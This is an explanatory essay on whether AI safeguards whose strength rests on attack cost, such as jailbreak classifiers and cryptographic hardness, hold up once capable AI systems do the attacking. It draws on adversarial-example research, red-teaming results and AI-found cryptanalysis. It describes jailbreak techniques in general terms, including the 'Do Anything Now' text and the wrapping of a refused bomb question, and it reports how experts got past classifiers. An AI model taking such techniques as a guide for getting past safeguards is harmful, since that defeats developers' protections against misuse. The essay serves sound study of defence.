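# Whether robustness based on attack cost survives attackers that are capable AI systems

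## What does it mean for robustness to rest on the cost of an attack?

In machine learning, a system is robust if it keeps behaving as its makers intend even when someone picks its inputs to make it fail. A few systems are robust because no input within stated limits makes them fail. Most are robust only because such inputs are hard to find. Finding one takes expert time, computation, queries to the system, money, and some risk of getting caught, which together make up the attack cost. Passwords and encryption have always relied on attack cost, and they generally work well. The safeguards on today's AI models rely on it too, but AI systems can now search for attacks, so this reliance needs re-examining.

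### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and safety classifiers

The problem first drew wide attention in image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described how a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input could make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. The standard illustration, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after the change. The change to each pixel is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel's range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record or a person to see. An input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness, note that small harmful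 changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, so an attacker has to search for them.

The usual worry with language models is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the simplest case, in which a model refuses a question about making a bomb but answers it once the user wraps it in additional text. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. One example is the "Do Anything Now" text, which users could attach to almost any request in the early days of ChatGPT.

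A safety classifier is a separate automated system that blocks harmful requests or answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such systems at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, using written rules about what to allow and what to block. Their example rules for chemistry allow a request to explain high-school chemistry and block a request for help purifying restricted chemicals. Classifiers are used alongside other safeguards (measures meant to stop misuse of a model), such as training the model to refuse and monitoring accounts.

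Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to most of a long series of questions, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on only one question helps such a person very little. So a model can occasionally answer a harmful question and still count as robust against the misuse its developer fears most.

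### An attack can exist without anyone finding it

Encryption is the clearest example of the difference between existence and discovery. Any cipher that uses a short key to protect a much longer message can be broken by trying every key. This attack is well known, but people still rely on such ciphers because trying every key would take too long.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether machine learning could have the same protection. They distinguished a world where attackers with realistic computing power can find adversarial examples nearly whenever they exist from one where the examples exist but finding them is computationally infeasible. The hope for the second world rests partly on the number of ways to alter an input, which grows exponentially with the input's size. If each pixel in a small image of 1,000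 pixels can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^1000 possible changes, a number with 478 digits.

A large number of possible changes does not prove that an attack is hard, because an attacker does not try them at random. On an ordinary image network, the attacker can calculate which direction of change increases the network's error most and step that way. Goodfellow and colleagues had a fast method for doing this in 2014. A large space is hard to search only if the attacker has no such guidance, and somebody has to establish whether that is true of the particular system.

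### Three claims that people make under one word

**No attack exists within the allowed changes.** This is information-theoretic robustness, and the evidence for it is a mathematical proof, often called a certificate. Brau and colleagues explain the cheapest way to get one. A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the highest. Suppose the designer has built the network so that its scores can change at most L times as fast as its input. Then, measuring changes by ordinary Euclidean distance, the answer cannot flip for any change smaller than

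(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 × L).

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the guaranteed radius is about 0.49. Every altered image within that distance gets the same label, however capable the attacker who made it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that one failed attack is not evidence of robustness, whereas a certificate holds whether or not any search finds something.

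The certificate is narrow, however. It doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, and Garg and colleagues pointed out that attackers could exceed the radii certified at the time and still produce inputs that looked unaltered to a person. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that wrongly calls the panda a gibbon can still have a valid certificate for "gibbon". The guarantee is also hard to compute for a network that wasn't designed for it, because exact checking of common network types is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers have tried to extend the idea to jailbreaks, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) offers a similar guarantee, valid up to a set number of changes to the input. For images, a guarantee against small changes covers much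 of what people care about, but a jailbreak can be several paragraphs of new text, and it is hard to say what counts as a small change to a request.

**Attacks exist, but finding one would require solving a problem assumed hard.** This is computational robustness, and it holds only against a bounded attacker, one with limited computation (usually a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem). Garg and colleagues showed that it is possible by building an example. In simplified form, they took a classifier that has adversarial examples and attached a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce, and the new classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input must therefore also forge a signature. An attacker with unlimited computation could do this by exhaustive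 search, but a bounded attacker could do it only by breaking a standard cryptographic scheme.

The evidence is again a proof, but it rests on one unproved hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm solves the underlying problem. The support for this assumption is that able people have long tried and failed to find such an algorithm. The example is also artificial, because pictures of pandas do not come with signatures. Garg and colleagues left open whether practical tasks such as image classification can have this kind of protection.

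**Attacks exist, and testers have measured the effort needed to find one.** When testers found none, their effort is a lower bound. The evidence comes from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had extracted answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

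The developers of the leading commercial models make this claim fairly openly. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its newly released Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* conceded that perfect resistance is probably not currently possible for any developer. It said the aim was to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to use monitoring to catch whatever gets through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the restrictions ended, repeated the point. Outside testing gives little reason to expect more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though for some models the search was taking its experts much longer than before.

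Three thousand hours of failed attacks don't prove that the next hour of attacks will fail. The figure applies to particular people using particular tools, and it may be quite different for an attacker with other tools. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this dependence on the attacker unusually explicit. It defines a model's robustness as the expected cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak, and it gives separate costs for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and drops the poor ones early, and for one who puts every candidate through the full test.

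### The work factor

The idea that the cost of an attack depends on the attacker is old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out principles for designing secure systems, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) borrowed the work factor principle from analysts of physical security, who compared the cost of getting around a protection with a potential attacker's resources.

Their example is a four-letter password. With 26 choices for each letter, there are 26^4 = 456,976 possible passwords. Someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, needs about 53 days to try them all, and might well give up. Someone whose computer can try a million passwords a second needs less than half a second. The password and the number of guesses are the same in both cases, so how strong the password is depends on who is guessing and with what.

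The defender can easily respond by using a longer password. Each additional random letter adds one keystroke for the user and multiplies the attacker's work by 26. At twelve letters, the machine that needed half a second needs roughly 3,000 years. A security parameter is a number that the defender can raise with little effort to make attacks take far more work. The usual example is key length in encryption. Raising it lets a defender withstand even a millionfold improvement in the attacker's equipment, provided the attacker has no better method than guessing.

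Saltzer and Schroeder listed the principle separately from their eight main ones and said that it applied "only imperfectly" to computers in general. It is easy to apply to passwords because one can count the guesses. But attackers get past many other protections indirectly, by waiting for a hardware fault or finding a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

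Jailbreaks look much more like the hunt than like the password. Nobody knows how many there are for a given model or how they are spread out, and no known classifier setting multiplies the attacker's work by 26. The trial that Sharma and colleagues ran included a small example of the indirect route. One report seemed at first to be a universal jailbreak, but a fault in the deployment had let a little text through after the classifier flagged it. An estimate of the classifier's own strength would not have included that fault.

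### When an attack is worth the cost

Attack cost protects a system only if it changes what attackers do. The simple rule is that a rational attacker goes ahead when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write it for cybercrime as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack.

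Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and brings in $5 per victim. It is very profitable against a program with ten million users but loses $50,000 against one with 10,000. The smaller program may be easier to break, but as Carlini and colleagues observe, it is not a thousand times easier, so criminals mostly leave it alone for reasons that have little to do with its quality. If the development cost fell to $1,000, the same attack on the smaller program would earn $49,000.

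This helps explain why so many attacks that would work never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

The rule fails when attackers do not weigh cost against profit. Carlini and colleagues attribute the Morris worm, an early internet attack, to curiosity, and the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website to ideology. States attack for reasons of national security and already have the resources they need. Someone who wants a chemical weapon is presumably not seeking profit either. A high cost can still stop such attackers, because they have budgets, but it has to exceed what they can afford, not just what the attack would earn.

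Robustness based on attack cost also fails when defenders overestimate that cost, as they often have. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers propose defences against adversarial examples without proofs, show that they stop the known attacks, and then see them weakened by stronger attacks or better-tuned versions of the old ones. Something similar has happened with classifiers for language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one version of Anthropic's system, no participant in the paid testing programme found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every target question. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. An estimate of the attack cost based on the programme alone would therefore have been too high.

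The first attacker has to discover the technique, but anyone who obtains it afterwards may be able to use it with almost no effort. A draft scale for jailbreak severity, which Anthropic published in July 2026, accounts for this by scoring how easily someone could obtain the technique. The score is zero if that would take months of specialist work and the maximum if the technique is already public.

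### The question, and two answers

Carlini and colleagues judged in May 2025 that language models were not yet as good as human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing its Mythos 5 model as better at this than all but the most skilled human experts. The cost of an attack is therefore changing, and the question is whether robustness that depends on this cost survives when the attacker is a capable AI system with large amounts of computation.

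One view is that robustness based on attack cost will not survive capable AI attackers, because expert hours are scarce only while the experts are human. A safeguard whose strength is measured in expert hours is like a four-letter password just before computers become fast enough to guess it. On this view, only safeguards based on proofs, and perhaps those based on hardness assumptions, will remain robust.

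The opposing answer is that attack costs have been falling for as long as computers have existed, and defenders have adjusted. Encryption survived enormous gains in computing speed because defenders lengthened their keys. Defenders of AI models can use the same AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, and some of the penalties an attacker risks, such as losing an account or their liberty, don't shrink as the attacker gets smarter.

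## What does a proof against bounded attackers promise?

Computational robustness assumes an attacker with limited computation. Whether the guarantee weakens as AI improves and developers add computation depends on exactly how it describes the attacker. Garg and colleagues described the attacker for machine learning as cryptographers do, using a game between an attacker and a challenger who plays the defender's part.

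### The game

The game concerns a classification task whose inputs are strings of symbols, and the number n sets their length.

1. The challenger draws labelled examples and trains a classifier on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example and gives the attacker both the input, x, and its correct label, y.
3. The attacker can run the classifier on other inputs and draw more examples from the same source. It then hands back an input x′.

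The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions, where b is the attacker's budget, and the classifier gives x′ a wrong label. The classifier can output a star instead of a label to flag possible tampering, and the attacker loses if its altered input gets a star. If the attacker returns x unaltered, it wins whenever the classifier outputs anything other than y, including a star. Without this rule, a classifier could output a star for every input and never lose.

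Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images of 1,000 pixels and b is 20. The attacker receives a picture of a panda and may flip up to 20 pixels. "Panda" still counts as the correct answer afterwards, which is reasonable for 20 pixels but would not be for 500. The rules otherwise favour the attacker, which knows the correct answer and is not cut off for making too many queries.

The adversarial risk is the chance of winning for the best attacker in a given class:

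AdvRisk(b, s) = the highest probability of winning that any circuit of size s can reach with budget b.

A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, which roughly measures how many steps the attack takes. An attacker that always returns x unchanged succeeds as often as the classifier errs on ordinary inputs, so the adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary error rate.

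Garg and colleagues call a learning method computationally robust with risk at most R if, for every polynomial s(n),

AdvRisk(b, s(n)) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

The last term is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^3 is not. The condition must hold for every polynomial bound on the number of attack steps, so a method that withstands attacks of n^2 steps but can be broken in n^5 steps does not qualify.

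Garg and colleagues proved that no bounded attacker can raise the risk of their classifier with digital signatures more than negligibly above the ordinary error rate. An unbounded attacker succeeds against it at least as often as against the same classifier without signatures.

The proof shows that a small program built around any successful attacker could forge signatures. Suppose an attacker wins noticeably more often than the classifier errs on unaltered inputs. The extra wins must come from altered inputs that pass the signature check, and each of these carries a valid signature on something the key holder never signed. If forgery is infeasible, no such attacker exists. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers that must always give an answer, such as one that reads traffic signs. There, the risk is negligible against bounded attackers but one half, the same as a coin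 toss, against unbounded ones.

### Why a more capable attacker gains nothing

The guarantee does not depend on how capable the attacker is, because the program around the attacker works the same way whether the altered input came from a person, a simple search or a language model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) points out that any machine-learning system carries out a finite sequence of arithmetic and logical operations, which can be compiled into a circuit of polynomial size. A trained model is therefore a circuit with its weights built in. Adversarial risk is a maximum over all circuits of a given size, so it already covers that model, later models and any program they might write, as long as the whole attack stays within the size limit.

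The definition also ignores the work of finding the circuit. However much a developer spends on training, only the gates needed to run the result count. The decades it may have taken to reach a mathematical insight used in the circuit don't count either. A more intelligent attacker may get closer to the best possible attack of size s, but it can't surpass it.

A rough calculation shows how much AI reasoning such a proof can cover. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), so a billion tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^21 operations. At a generous thousand gates per operation, that is about 2^81 gates, and a million such runs take about 2^101. If a signature scheme resists every circuit of 2^110 gates, all million runs together have almost no chance of forging a signature, whatever method the model devises.

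All of this depends on the unproved hardness assumption, and a capable attacker could discover that it is false. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported in late November that AI had not publicly shown it could break widely used modern encryption.

An attacker could also succeed by violating the theorem's assumptions. In the signature construction, each input carries the public key for checking its signature, encoded so that replacing the key takes more than b changes. An attacker allowed enough changes could substitute its own key and sign whatever it liked, with almost no computation. The theorem also doesn't cover someone who steals a signing key or finds a bug in the program that checks signatures. It models attackers as ordinary circuits, which excludes quantum computers, and those can solve some problems, such as factoring,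 far faster than any known ordinary method. A defender worried about quantum attackers needs an assumption that holds against them too.

The game is useful in practice because an attacker can use it to demonstrate a break. If the challenger's own steps are efficient, anyone who claims to have broken the guarantee can support the claim by playing repeatedly and winning more often than the stated risk allows.

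### Asymptotic and concrete guarantees

The definition so far is asymptotic. It applies as n grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for a system of any fixed size. A negligible amount must eventually become small, but this may happen only at sizes far beyond those in use. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) used polynomial time in the same way and warned that it is a coarse proxy for efficiency.

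The proxy can be wrong in either direction. An attack that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but at n = 128 it needs 2^700 steps, which nobody will ever perform. An attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is not polynomial, so a scheme could satisfy the definition even though this attack works. Yet at n = 256 the attack takes only 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which a machine doing 10^21 steps a second would finish in about a fiftieth of a second.

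This could happen in the signature construction. A forged signature uses up part of the attacker's budget, so Garg and colleagues needed short signatures to let an unbounded attacker succeed with a small change. They chose signatures whose length grows only as a power of log n. If the length is (log₂ n)^2 bits, then at n = 256 a signature has 64 bits and an attacker can try them all. The theorem would still be true, but a system of that size would be worthless. A 128-bit signature would require an n of roughly 2,600.

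A concrete guarantee avoids the problem by giving numbers. Garg and colleagues remark that their definition can be stated this way, with a fixed bound on the risk and no negligible term. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of ordinary inputs, and no circuit of 2^100 gates can forge a signature with probability above one in a million. Then no attacker of slightly under 2^100 gates that makes only the allowed changes to an input succeeds more than 5.0001% of the time. The limit is slightly under 2^100 because the program that turns the attacker into a forger needs some gates too. If the claim did not include 2^100 or some other number of steps, a buyer could not tell which attackers it covers.

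In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) let the attacker submit any input and let the defender flag inputs that look unnatural. They proved that every classification task that a circuit of size somewhat below √S can learn has at least one of the following: a single attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that holds against every attacker much smaller than √S.

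Głuch and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from an earlier result of this type. A defender with a computing budget of about T^2 can build a defence against an attacker with budget T, whenever such a defence exists. If the attacker uses 10^21 operations, the defender may need 10^42. The rule gives a sufficient amount of computation, so a particular task may well need less. But it shows that a proof can hold against every attacker with a given budget and still be useless because nobody has enough computing power to build the defence.

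### Keys against growing computation

Cryptography avoids this problem because the defender can raise the security parameter with little extra computation. Suppose the best attack on a cipher is to try every key, and attackers' computation grows tenfold a year for ten years, a total factor of 10^10, or about 2^33. Each extra key bit doubles the number of keys, so adding 34 bits more than offsets the decade of growth.

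At 10^21 keys a second, trying all 2^128 keys of a 128-bit cipher takes 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or about 10^10 years. After the ten years of growth, the same search takes about 13 months, which would leave a defender still using 128-bit keys vulnerable. Moving to 162-bit keys, which are about four bytes longer, would raise the search time above 10^10 years again.

With 256-bit keys, energy becomes an obstacle too. By a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A search that erases a single bit for each of 2^256 keys therefore needs at least

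1.2 × 10^77 × 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 3.3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun gives off roughly 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use all of its present output for nearly 3 × 10^22 years. Better chips can't avoid this bound if they compute irreversibly. Reversible computers could avoid it in principle, and a quantum computer could search 2^256 keys in around 2^128 steps.

These figures assume that the attacker guesses keys, and a better method would change them completely. If someone found an attack on the 128-bit cipher that took only 2^64 steps, the search of 10^10 years would shrink to a fiftieth of a second. Doubling the key length would restore the old margin if the new attack still took 2^(n/2) steps on an n-bit key. But if the attack took n^3 steps, even a million-bit key would take only 10^18 steps to break, or a thousandth of a second on the same machine. The hardness assumption is that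 the attacker's work grows exponentially with key length, and the defender's advantage depends on that growth.

### What an efficient solver for NP would do

Garg and colleagues proved that computational robustness requires a hardness assumption. If bounded attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, must be hard on average. A problem is hard on average if an efficient procedure can routinely generate hard instances of it, which is a stronger property than having a few hard instances.

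The argument turns the search for an adversarial example into a puzzle. To make the puzzle, one trains the classifier and draws an example, as the challenger does. One then writes the conditions "x′ is within b changes of x" and "the classifier gives x′ a label other than y" as a logical formula. A standard method does this efficiently because both conditions are easy to check. Any assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula describes a successful adversarial example.

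Suppose unbounded attackers succeed on 60% of examples and bounded attackers on at most 5%. Then at least 60% of the formulas have solutions, but efficient algorithms solve at most 5%. Garg and colleagues widened this gap by combining many formulas into one, until nearly every combined formula had a solution and efficient algorithms almost never found one. The proof requires that examples be easy to generate, that distances be easy to check, and that the gap be at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n.

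The theorem also implies that if someone found an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP (so that P = NP), bounded attackers would do essentially as well as unbounded ones. An attacker would write down the formula, solve it, and read off the adversarial example. The signatures would fail too. Certificates that rule out attacks altogether would still hold, and they would be easier to obtain because exact checking of neural networks, now infeasible in general, would become efficient.

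"Efficient" is again meant asymptotically, and this time the vagueness may help the defender. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would settle the mathematical question but be too slow to break anything. Basu and Sabin quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, formerly of the US standards agency NIST, as saying that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice.

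Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and recent AI results have changed at least one expert's confidence only slightly. Aaronson (2026), a leading complexity theorist, writes in the blog post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence fell from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving logical formulas takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. It rose to 96% when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP could still be true after the refutation, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial. But the refutation is a warning about concrete guarantees, which depend on the actual number of steps. The short signatures in Garg and colleagues' construction assume functions that are exponentially hard to invert. The refutation does not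 by itself rule out such functions, but their existence is a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Experts disagree about how soon the P versus NP question will be settled. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", whereas Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish the guarantee. It would show that some instances of some problems are hard, but signatures need hard instances that the defender can generate on demand together with their solutions. The puzzles in the converse theorem come without solutions, because whoever generates one does not know an adversarial example that solves it. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers is enough to build cryptography.

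### Image classification and other ordinary tasks

Garg and colleagues had no proof for natural tasks such as image classification, where inputs carry no signatures. They saw some hope in defences that seem to resist attack, although nobody has proved them free of adversarial examples. They suggested that researchers could perhaps prove more about such defences by considering only bounded attackers.

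For some tasks, however, computational hardness cannot protect the defender. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies tasks in which each part of the input varies independently of the others and the attacker's budget is the number of parts it may change. It shows that efficient attackers can find adversarial examples for these tasks by changing only a small fraction of a long input. The result does not settle whether hardness can protect image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other and so do not vary independently.

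Computational hardness may also work against the defender. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task for which a very robust classifier exists. Under an assumption related to the difficulty of factoring, no efficient learning method can find that classifier, because it needs the factors of a large number and the training examples do not reveal them.

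Gluch and colleagues give a simpler case, in which computational hardness protects the attacker. Each natural input contains an unencrypted label of 0 or 1 and an encrypted copy of it. A classifier learns to read the unencrypted label and is always right on these inputs. The attacker picks two labels at random, displays one and encrypts the other, and the encrypted one counts as correct. A defender who cannot break the encryption can neither detect the attack nor do better than guessing, although the attack takes very little computation.

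Degwekar and colleagues doubted that ordinary tasks are hard in this way. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient method can learn one, the task yields one-way functions, which are easy to compute, hard to reverse, and basic to cryptography. They would be surprised if image classification yielded such functions. They suggested, more hopefully, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn one, which researchers have not yet found. If they are right, better training could produce image classifiers that stay robust however much computation the attacker has.

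## Can AI systems break the hardness assumptions themselves?

AI can weaken people's reasons for believing a hardness assumption, but no attacker can make a true assumption false. Whether a fast method for factoring large numbers exists, for example, doesn't depend on how capable AI models are. For nearly every assumption in use, much of the reason to believe it is that able people have looked for a fast method and failed to find one, and a more capable AI system may find one they missed.

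The value of a failed search as evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose a cryptographer gives a new scheme a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. If expert reviewers would have found such a flaw with probability 80%, their failure lowers the chance to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If reviewers had only a 20% probability of finding an attack that exists, their failure to find one lowers the chance that it exists to about 8%, and the cryptographer has learned very little from the review. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real scheme, but the AI attacks of 2026 give some idea of which earlier searches were thorough.

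### Attacks that exist but that nobody knows

Sometimes a fast attack is certain to exist even though nobody knows how to write it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which people use to check that nobody has altered the file. The hash function SHA-1 produces 160-bit strings, and there are far more than 2^160 possible files, so some pairs of files must produce the same string. Someone who has such a pair, called a collision, can swap one file for the other and the check will still pass. A two-line program that prints a collision would run almost instantly, but nobody could write it until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found a collision after roughly 2^63 steps of computation.

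*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) treats this as a problem of definition. If a definition of security counts only the steps an attack takes to run, and not the work of finding it, then no fixed hash function is secure, because a two-line program that prints a collision is a successful attack. Signatures avoid the problem because the defender draws a random key, and no short program written beforehand can contain the answer for every key. For hash functions, Rogaway proposed that theorems give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a system into a collision. Anyone who knew how to break the system would then also know a collision, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody knows one.

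This kind of protection depends on nobody knowing a collision, even though collisions exist. An AI system that found one would end the protection without refuting any theorem. Factoring is different because nobody knows whether a fast method exists. If one does, an AI system might find it at any time.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its developers include researchers at Leiden University and CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two years of expert review in a selection process run by the US standards agency NIST when Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in it.

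Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together in an isolated environment with mathematical software and published papers. The one human involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which HAWK is built. This person mostly gave advice on project management. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible. A second found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack worked. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

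Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They had not established whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently, and the model found one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the old margin. But efficiency was the main reason to choose HAWK over its rivals, and larger keys would remove most of that advantage. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

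Here AI supplied a mathematical idea, though people disagree about how new it was. Birch calls it genuinely new mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), says that the attack extends well-known tools and simply applies them much more thoroughly than before. If Green is right, the result is weaker evidence of the model's originality than of a gap in the review, which had left a promising and fairly accessible line of attack unfinished. People have also overturned assumptions late in the process. Anthropic notes that SIKE, another NIST candidate, was found to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

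The same project also used Mythos Preview to attack reduced versions of two older ciphers, AES and LEA. AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, scrambles its input in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. Against 7 of the usual 10 rounds, Mythos Preview improved on the best earlier attack by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack still needs 2^105 chosen texts encrypted under the victim's key, or about 6 × 10^32 bytes. The gain was far larger against 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2^98 texts and 2^86 steps of work, while Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Two ciphers are a small sample, but the larger gain on LEA is consistent with people having searched for attacks on AES, a standard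 since 2001, much more thoroughly.

The AES work also shows why an AI system's failure to find an attack can be weak evidence. In its first runs, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find and suggested changing the target. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need prompting. The model then rewrote its own set-up and, with a few more messages of encouragement, kept working until it found the attack. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic could have reported that its best model had tried AES and failed.

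Two researchers took nearly a month to check the AES result, and Green thinks verification is now the bottleneck in this kind of research. But slow verification gives defenders little protection, because attackers can easily check an attack they are able to run by seeing whether it recovers a key.

### Factoring and the number field sieve

The encryption and signature system RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The record for its public challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. In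 Scientific American, Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, called the 862-bit result "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit". In both cases AI improved the engineering and made it easier to use spare hardware, but it didn't supply a new factoring method.

The best known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. The standard estimate of the steps it needs to factor a number N is

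exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ].

For an 896-bit number N, ln N is about 621 and the whole exponent is 56.74. For a 2048-bit number, ln N is about 1,420 and the exponent is 81.02. The ratio between the two estimates is e^24.28, or about 3.5 × 10^10. The estimates leave out a correction that shrinks as N grows, so the ratios in the table are rough.

| Size of the number | Estimated work, with 896 bits as 1 |
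|---|---|
| 829 bits (record from 2020) | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 0.39 |
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1024 bits | 30 |
| 2048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 |
| 3072 bits | 1.3 × 10^17 |

On this estimate, the two September records together represent about a sevenfold increase in work over 2020, which is modest for six years of better hardware. A 1024-bit key is only about 30 times harder than the current record, so Weis is plausibly right that many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break one. But machines that factored an 896-bit number in a week would need about 670 million years to factor a 2048-bit one.

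More computation alone would close that gap slowly, and the defender can reopen it by moving to 3072 bits, which multiplies the attacker's work by nearly four million. A better algorithm could close it much faster. People have already found one such improvement, the number field sieve. The quadratic sieve, the best general method of the 1980s, needs about exp[√(ln N × ln ln N)] steps, which at 2048 bits is roughly 800 million times as many as the number field sieve needs.

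A variant of the number field sieve replaces the 64/9 in the formula with 32/9, but it works only on numbers of certain special forms. If someone found a way to factor ordinary RSA numbers equally fast, a 2048-bit key would take only about 1,900 times as much work as the 896-bit record took. Nobody knows how to do this or has proved it impossible.

Google DeepMind made a smaller advance in method in November. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the lab's agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor such keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computation at a factor of 3.5 and the number of queries needed for one forgery at four billion, which would take 46 days at a thousand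 queries a second. If the queries have to go to the device that holds the key, its owner has plenty of time to notice them. These AI-contributed improvements to known attacks matter for 1024-bit keys, which were already weak, but an attacker would need about twenty successive 3.5-fold reductions to bring the computation for a 2048-bit key down to that of the September record.

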